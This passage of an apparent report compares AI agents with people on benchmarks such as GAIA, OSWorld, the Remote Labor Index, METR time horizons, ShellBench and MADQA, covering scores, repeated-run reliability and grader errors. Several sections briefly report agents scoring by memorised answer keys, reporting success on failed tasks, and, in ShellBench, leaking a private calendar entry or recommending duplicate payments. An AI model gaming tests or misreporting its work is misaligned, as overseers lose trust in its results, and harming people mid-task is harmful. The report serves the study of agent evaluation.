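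Terminal-Bench 2.0 also had some faults of this kind. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that some repairs made tasks stricter, by removing undeserved passes or tightening the instructions, and that this lowered pass rates. The overall rise in scores is therefore a net result, and the overly strict graders must have lowered the better agents' scores by more than that rise.

Exposure to the answers in training also narrows the gap, because the people in a human trial normally haven't seen them. If a model has memorized the answers to a tenth of the questions, an agent that would otherwise solve 60% scores 64%. Mialon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling question writers to choose answers that did not appear in plain text on the web. They also published answers to only 166 of GAIA's questions and withheld the other 300. They argued that anyone who suspected memorization could check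 the agent's reasoning, which GAIA's grader ignores.

Some published scores come from the questions with public answers. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard page, for example, reports agents' results on a public set of 165 questions. A model may have seen those answers in training, so a high score there is weaker evidence of ability than the same score on the withheld questions. If the same agent scored much higher on the public questions than on the withheld ones, that would suggest its model had seen the answers, unless the public questions were easier.

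An agent can also score above the ceiling by remembering answers, which may be one reason the best model passed more SWE-Bench Pro tasks than OpenAI's reviewers considered sound. Researchers could test for exposure to GAIA's answers by using the wrong reference answers that users of Hugging Face's forum have reported. If a report is correct and an agent is unlikely to make the same mistake on its own, an agent that gives the wrong answer has probably seen the answer key.

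## How large is the gap between agents and people now?

On short questions with checkable answers, the best agents now do about as well as people or better, but they still fall short of professionals on most whole projects. These findings come from different measures. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, with agents and people given the same questions. In a quality comparison, judges decide whether an agent's finished work is at least as good as a professional's. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. A figure of 50% means something different for each measure, and one measure cannot be converted into another.

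### Accuracy on the same questions

GAIA has one of the longest records, starting in 2023, when people got 92% of its questions right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%, a gap of 77 points. In 2025, researchers at Princeton ran 23 combinations of model and agent software on the public questions for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4, got 64.85% right, which left a gap of 27 points. The gap was 22 points at the easiest level (72% for the agent, 94% for people) and 45 points at the hardest (42% against 87%), although only 26 of the public questions are at the hardest level.

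The software around the model made a big difference in these runs. With the Princeton group's own agent software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24%. It answered one fewer question correctly than Claude Opus 4 and cost $122 to run, compared with $666 for Opus 4. With different agent software and the same high reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.76%, which widened its gap with people from 28 points to 56.

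The top score in June 2026 was 93.36%, on the roughly 300 questions whose answers are withheld. Its 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 96%, so this result shows no clear difference between the agent and the people tested in 2023.

OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, shows a similar change. Its makers reported in 2024 that computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agent, based on GPT-4, completed about 12%. In June 2026, the trade publication R&D World (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version. Both scores are higher than the students', but the students worked on the original tasks, some of which were broken. People would probably do better on the repaired tasks, which could shrink or erase the best agent's 13-point lead.

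AI companies now mostly report scores on newer versions of OSWorld, without human scores for comparison. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. All three scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. They can't be compared with the students' 72%, because both the tasks and the scoring have changed.

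The agents' lead is largest on BrowseComp. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, while human trainers scored about 25% in 2025. The trainers' two-hour limit favours the agents, because finding an obscure fact often means reading many pages, and agents read much faster than people.

The measured gap between agents and people can also depend on the test's settings. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in unfamiliar environments, where it must work out how they behave and what the goal is. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the same model with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to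 keep. OpenAI used its own software and says that the two settings it changed better match real use. Both results are fair for the conditions stated, but only OpenAI's supports a claim that the model matches people.

### An old gap in a new paper

People are still far ahead of agents on at least one recent benchmark. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, March 2026) reports that people completed 69.25% of 374 tasks, while agents completed 23.85% on average. The tasks are mostly in Chinese and come largely from questions people posted on forums and social media. Some require an agent to read files, look at images or follow a video.

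The 23.85% is the average score of five products: Manus (35.29%), OpenAI Deep Research (27.54%), Perplexity Research (23.80%), Coze Space (18.45%) and Gemini Deep Research (14.17%). AWorld, an open-source framework that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 15.51%. Of the five language models tested without an agent framework, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 16.85%, and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B all scored below 10%.

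All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier. Rerunning the tests with agents from late 2026 would probably show a much smaller gap, since the best GAIA score rose by almost 30 points between the Princeton runs and June 2026.

Missing features also explain some of the gap. The researchers counted a task as failed if the product could not accept its attachment, which is why Gemini Deep Research scored zero on tasks with images, audio or video. On tasks with text files, it scored 24%, Manus scored 38% and people scored 73%. So missing features did not cause most of the gap at the time of testing, at least for the best agent. The human score is harder to judge because the paper doesn't describe the people or their working conditions.

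### Work judged against a professional's

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects.

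In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be 99 of the 240 projects. On the same list, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, and Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series, 17.9%. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%, so its lead is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of projects.

OpenAI's GDPval applies the same idea to a wider range of jobs. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Human judges decide whether the model's work matches or exceeds a skilled worker's (*OpenAI's Latest Model Is Scarily Good at These Important Work Functions*, 2025). GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 83% by April 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test*, AI Newspaper Today). OpenAI's main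 results for GPT-6 Astra in September do not include GDPval.

It's tempting to read these percentages as if people scored 100%, but they wouldn't. Suppose a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did every task again. If judges called a share $t$ of the pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, the second professional's work would count as at least as good in

$$t+\frac{1-t}{2}=\frac{1+t}{2}$$

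of the cases. With 20% ties, that is 60%. GPT-5.4's 83% is therefore above parity with the professionals unless judges called about two thirds of the pairs a tie. By the same reasoning, Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is below parity but may be closer to it than the missing 59 points suggest. A trial in which a second freelancer did the same projects would settle how close.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure different things. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% of GDPval's tasks, but GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model, succeeded on 20.8% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The scores probably differ mainly because of the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects end in a product such as an animation, a 3D model or a game, which a single visible flaw can spoil. Neither score measures the share of all professional work that AI can do, though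 people often quote them that way.

A third benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses projects that experts had already finished, and code rather than human judges does all the grading, according to *Agents’ Last Exam* by the data company Snorkel AI. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that more than 250 professionals contributed 1,490 assignments that would normally take hours to weeks, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufacturing part. An agent passes an assignment only if everything it delivers is complete and correct. In July 2026, the best system, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of all assignments and 8.6% of the hardest ones. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none of the hardest ones.

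By autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam* with a pass rate of 38.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. The page lists 147 public tasks, so some of the rise since July may come from a different selection of tasks. GPT-6 Astra gets 59.3% on the leaderboard's more lenient score. OpenAI's announcement prints that figure under the benchmark's name, so a reader could easily think the model finishes 59% of the tasks, when it finishes about a third.

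GPT-6 Astra's run cost an estimated $1,100 and took 146 hours, or about $7.50 and one hour per task if it covered the 147 public tasks once. At that price, an employer who can quickly tell good work from bad might find a pass rate of a third useful, but the low price doesn't help much if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

Epoch AI tested six current models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). This is one employer's judgment, but the six include the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

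### The length of task an agent can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent on all the tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$, because its chance of success is one half when $t = h$. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured in human time, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

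The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is above 50%. For example, if $k$ is 0.86, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of only eight hours.

To get $t$, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product. These professionals are new to the task, like a recent hire or a freelancer, and METR thinks someone who already knew the project would be faster.

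Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, and a third gives up after 10. The geometric mean of the successes is 3 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 10 hours to finish, the mean for all three is at least about 4.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in November and found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate is less sensitive to these choices, as the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

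Data on how long people take are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for current agents. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR then added much longer tasks and published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase a year. METR's original data had shown a doubling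 every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a little over threefold a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so "a working week" gives only the order of magnitude.

The same proportional increase in human time adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

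The horizon also shrinks when the tasks come from real work. Faisal describes a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate on employees' own tasks was about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure, and the two companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the direction fits METR's findings that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

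### Where people still lead

The table puts the main results together. A year in the "People" column shows that the human score is older than the agent's.

| What was compared | Date | System | Agent | People | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, correct answers | 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 15% | 92% | Annotators new to the questions |
| GAIA, public questions | 2025 | Princeton's agent with Claude Opus 4 | 64.85% | 92% (2023) | The same annotators |
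| GAIA, withheld questions | June 2026 | Top system on Hugging Face | 93.36% | 92% (2023) | The same annotators |
| OSWorld, completed tasks | 2024 | Agent based on GPT-4 | 12% | 72% | Computer science students |
| OSWorld-Verified, completed tasks | June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | 72% (2024, original tasks) | The same students |
| BrowseComp, correct answers | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | about 25% (2025) | Trainers, who could stop after two hours |
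| LiveAgentBench, completed tasks | March 2026 | Manus | 35.29% | 69.25% | Not described |
| Remote Labor Index, work at least as good | October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Set the standard | Paid freelancers |
| Remote Labor Index, work at least as good | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Set the standard | Paid freelancers |
| GDPval, work at least as good | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Set the standard | Professionals in 44 occupations |
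| GDPval, work at least as good | By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83% | Set the standard | Professionals in 44 occupations |
| Agents' Last Exam, assignments passed | July 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 26.2% | Finished the projects earlier | Experts in 55 industries |
| Agents' Last Exam, assignments passed | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | Finished the projects earlier | Experts in 55 industries |
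| METR, length of task | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Human time is the unit | Software, machine-learning and security professionals; mostly estimated times |

Agents have matched or passed people on tasks that have one short answer or a result that a program can check. People still lead on most freelance projects, on long assignments in which every part has to be right, and on some work that depends on judgment. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

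One explanation is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check a proof or a piece of code, but much harder when success is hard to define or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, people's lead on judgment should last longer than their lead on GAIA did.

The evidence for a general human advantage in judgment is thin. METR has few judgment tasks, and many professionals would also fail to meet a benchmark designer's standard for a useful evaluation. The best agent did slightly better than the researchers on SlackBench's questions about colleagues' behaviour.

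Agents are also improving at designing evaluations. A year before METR's update, every model's designs were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", although METR's staff still didn't want to use them.

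## What does the gap reveal about how reliable agents are?

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, usually with one attempt at each, so it is not a direct measure of reliability. When agents fail at some tasks that people complete, the gap in scores does not by itself show that agents are undependable. Agents have now caught up with people on several benchmarks, but that does not show they are as dependable as people either.

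### Does a dependable agent have to be perfect?

Mialon and colleagues built GAIA around a version of this argument. They thought that general intelligence in AI depends on whether a system is as robust as the average person on simple but tedious questions. They also argued that a system can work alone if it makes no errors, but that someone still has to supervise it if it gets even 1% of a task wrong.

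GAIA is too small to distinguish these two systems. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of answering all 300 withheld questions correctly (0.99³⁰⁰), so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out an error rate of about 1%.

People don't meet the standard of zero errors either. GAIA's annotators got about 8% of the valid questions wrong, which Mialon and colleagues attributed to slips. If eight people each had an independent 92% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight would be right only 51% of the time. Employers still let people work unsupervised, because most slips do little harm or someone notices them in time. People therefore succeed at these tasks only on average, and an error rate alone doesn't determine whether a person or an agent needs supervision.

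### The same average can hide very different agents

Suppose two agents each pass 90% of a benchmark's tasks. One always fails the same tenth, and the other fails each task one time in ten. A single run gives them about the same score, but repeated runs would distinguish them.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this difference with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

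| Agent | One attempt | All eight attempts pass (pass^8) | At least one of eight passes (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always passes 80% of tasks, passes the rest half the time | 90% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Fails every task one time in ten | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |

If an agent passes a task in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

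$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. For example, five attempts form ten pairs. If four of the five attempts succeeded, six of the pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

When failures are easy to notice and undo, the erratic agent in the last row is more useful despite its low pass^8, because a second attempt leaves only 1% of tasks undone. The agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks gains nothing from a second attempt, though a person can take over those tasks once someone identifies them. Erratic failures do the most harm when nobody checks the result or when the agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as sending money.

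Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts (pass^8). Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always passed the same tasks. It must therefore have passed some tasks almost every time and others much less predictably. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, a language model that words its request differently each time. Real customer-service agents also have to cope with varied wording.

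### What repeated runs have found

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group of friends or replying to a clinic. It based the tasks on more than 10 million requests that people made to AI assistants. Nearly every model ran in five kinds of agent software, at three levels of effort and with three attempts per task, for a total of 53,100 runs.

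| | One attempt | At least one of three passes | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all combinations of model and software | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. By that classification, GPT-6 Astra solved 49% of ShellBench's tasks consistently and 26% inconsistently, and it never solved the other 25%. About a third of its failed attempts were on tasks that it passed in another attempt under the same conditions. A single run can't show whether a failure is one of these or comes from a lack of ability.

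An agent can have a stable average score without performing consistently on individual tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make programs run faster. When the same agent repeated the whole benchmark, its average score typically moved by 0.6 to 3.9 points, but its result on any one task moved by 6.9 to 13.2 points. The average moved less because the rises and falls on different tasks mostly cancelled out.

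Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to be robust to this kind of randomness because its grader looks only at the final answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found otherwise. They ran 15 models five times on GAIA's 165 public questions and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, and all of the models were fairly inconsistent. For each task, they calculated consistency as

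$$(2p-1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because steady failure earns full marks, this formula may partly explain why they found smaller models often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, caused faults in the agents' tools and asked the agents how confident they were. Most models handled the faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

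The newest models in that comparison, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were from mid-2026. The overall reliability score also depends on choices that not everyone would make. For example, an agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor who has to approve the procedure but not to someone who only wants the answer.

### Equal scores on MADQA

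*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) shows that equal scores can hide large differences between people and an agent. It introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF documents, including tax forms, police reports and restaurant menus. One question asks for total building-permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single report covers all six years, so the agent has to find two reports and add up the figures.

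People and agents answered 500 of the questions with the same keyword search engine. The people and the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. The choice of questions favoured the people, because the researchers had deliberately included 100 that none of 16 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, had answered in an earlier round.

People and the agent often failed on different questions. People correctly answered 54 questions that the agent missed, and the agent correctly answered 53 that people missed. At least one of them was right on about 93% of the questions. Cohen's kappa was only 0.24 between people and the agent, compared with about 0.43 between pairs of models with similar accuracy. This suggests that a person would catch more of an agent's mistakes than a second model would. Some of the disagreement may be chance, however, since a second group of people would also have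 disagreed with the first on some questions.

The agent did worse on questions that combine several pages of one document, scoring 66.8% to people's 79.6%. With a single search, people could answer about 50% of questions and the agent about 12%, and the agent caught up only after about nine steps. When a search failed, people quickly tried something different, while agents often made only small changes to their search terms.

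To measure how well people and agents judge when to stop, the researchers put each one's questions in order of effort, from the fewest steps to the most. They then went through the list and added up the difference between each result $y_j$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the average $\bar y$:

$$D_m=\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\bar y),\qquad K=\max D_m-\min D_m.$$

The sum starts at $D_0 = 0$. If quick answers are mostly right and long searches mostly fail, the sum climbs and then falls, which makes $K$ large. For example, $K$ is 2.5 for five quick right answers followed by five slow wrong ones, but 0.5 if right and wrong answers alternate.

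People's $K$ was 14.6, the Gemini agent's was 25.8, and the other agents' ranged from 22.9 to 73.2. For 500 questions at 82% accuracy, chance alone would give a $K$ of about 11, so people's failures had little to do with the number of steps they took. The agents put a lot of work into questions they then got wrong.

A high $K$ doesn't prove bad judgment, because hard questions need more searching and are also easier to get wrong. People show the same pattern when effort is measured in time instead of steps. They correctly answered 86% of the questions that took them less than a minute and 68% of those that took more than ten minutes.

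In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a talk on MADQA at the machine-learning conference ICML, Borchmann (2026) concludes that agents are five times less efficient than people and can't be trusted to know when to stop. Agents are still cheaper. Running the 500 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the search engine cost $45, while people, who took 3.3 minutes per question on average, would cost about $410 at $15 an hour.

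Poor judgment about when to stop becomes expensive when nothing limits the agent. When the same Claude model could write its own programs to read the documents, it cost $850 and its score fell from 80.6% to 70.5%.

### Whether anyone notices, and what a failure costs

Two agents with the same score can save a person very different amounts of work. Suppose each fails ten tasks in a hundred. If one reports that it is stuck on those ten, a person has only those ten to do. If the other reports success every time, the person has to check all hundred or accept ten errors.

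Rabanser and colleagues looked for this difference in the agents' stated confidence. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that passes 90% of its tasks and reports 90% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help identify the failures. Confidence helps with that only if it is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. On GAIA, newer models' confidence was not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the most recent models it was worse.

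Most benchmarks also give every failure the same grade. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that determined the choice. In 331 of 531 attempts, the agent chose the right restaurant and failed only because it left out a required file. Those attempts got the same grade as one in which the agent chose a restaurant that was closed for a private event.

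An agent can also pass on correctness and still make a serious mistake. ShellBench grades safety separately, with criteria such as not revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic. Among the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% broke at least one safety criterion. In a task about freight bills, 40% of all attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

The 9.9% figure probably overstates the rate of harmful behaviour. Koc and colleagues studied the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in the tasks meant for public release, and an agent can fail six of them just by not mentioning something. Human annotators also confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked. Still, a payment error can cost far more than the task was worth. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where averaging would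 hide a rare disaster.

### When the measuring software fails

Benchmarks sometimes mark a correct agent as wrong because the question is broken. Broken questions can't easily explain inconsistency, though, because a good agent will fail a question with a wrong reference answer every time. Such questions lower the average score and pass^8 by about the same proportion. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all of τ-bench's airline tasks with results on the 26 that earlier researchers had found to be sound. Accuracy and calibration were better on the sound tasks, but consistency was not reliably better. Calibration improved because a wrong reference answer makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

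An erratic grader is a more serious problem for pass^k. If an agent succeeds every time but the grader wrongly fails 5% of its attempts at random, its measured pass^8 is only 66%. ShellBench uses GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge for 90 of its 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the inconsistency in ShellBench's results must therefore come from the judge, though the published figures don't show how much.

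Software can also fail to grade an agent at all. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined the τ-bench airline results on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Nine models had been run both in agent software written for the benchmark and in a general-purpose agent. On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database, the general agent scored 13 percentage points lower. This gap alone does not show that general agents are worse at customer service.

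The grader scored only 51% of the general agent's conversations, compared with 98% of the specialized agent's. τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for example when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general agent often sent a closing message and quit before that point, and the leaderboard recorded these conversations as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap with the specialized agent.

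Most of the new passes came from tasks that only require the agent to look things up. As with τ-bench's impossible requests, an agent can pass these by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general agent's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu's correction applies equally to both agents, so it removes the evidence for a 13-point gap, but it doesn't show that the general agent helped 43% of its customers.

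Liu found other errors in the same leaderboard. Of the 94 rows Liu could match to a stored run, 44 listed twice the true cost, so the leaderboard's figure of $666 for Claude Opus 4's run on GAIA may also be too high. In 68% of the stored airline records, the list of the agent's actions included some that the grader had taken to work out the correct result. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct solution. Anyone using these records to judge how carefully an agent works would partly be judging the grader's actions.

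The Princeton team confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but did not change the archived numbers. The 13-point gap was between two agents. The same error would also widen a gap between agents and people, because human answers rarely go through the same software.

### What a comparison of reliability would need

To show that agents are less reliable than people, researchers would need people to attempt the same tasks more than once. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last, but a person remembers the answer and would need equivalent versions of the task, such as the same pressure calculation for several different mountains. Using a different person for each attempt is easier, but it mixes one person's slips with differences in ability between people.

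The comparison would also have to record how serious both human and agent errors were. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include the frequency and severity of errors, how often the agent recovered, and how long it took to return to a safe state. It also recommends setting minimum standards before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Keeping the same records for people would show whether they make fewer serious mistakes or just notice more of them.

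A fair comparison also requires that people and agents have the same tools. In MADQA, people's scores rose from 82.2% to 99.4% when they were given the pages that contained the answer instead of having to search for them. Comparing people who had been given the pages with an agent that had to search would have shown a gap of 17 points, almost all of it due to the search.

Benchmarks rarely supply all of this, and many lack even repeated runs of the agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers report a score from one run per task. From 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, they concluded that an apparent improvement of two or three points may be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs, and detecting one point takes about 36.

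Benchmarks that repeat their tests often repeat only some of them. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, repeats them only for its best agent, which it runs three times. The 95% confidence intervals it reports for individual fields extend just one standard deviation in each direction. With three runs, they should be about two and a half times as wide. Liu cites an audit of 50 software repositories for agent research, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

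Grading for harmful or forbidden actions is more common. In 15 of the 27 agent benchmarks that Koc and colleagues list, breaking a safety rule or policy can affect the grade. They chose benchmarks similar to their own, so the share among all agent benchmarks may be lower. Most of these grades don't distinguish a small violation from a disastrous one.

Repeated attempts by the same person are the rarest kind of data. In the GAIA and K-BrowseComp trials, each person answered a question only once. MADQA is the best of these comparisons because it gave people and agents the same search engine and recorded the effort of both. However, its description of the human trial mentions no repeated attempts, and its accuracy score treats all wrong answers alike. ShellBench has repeated runs and safety criteria but no human score.
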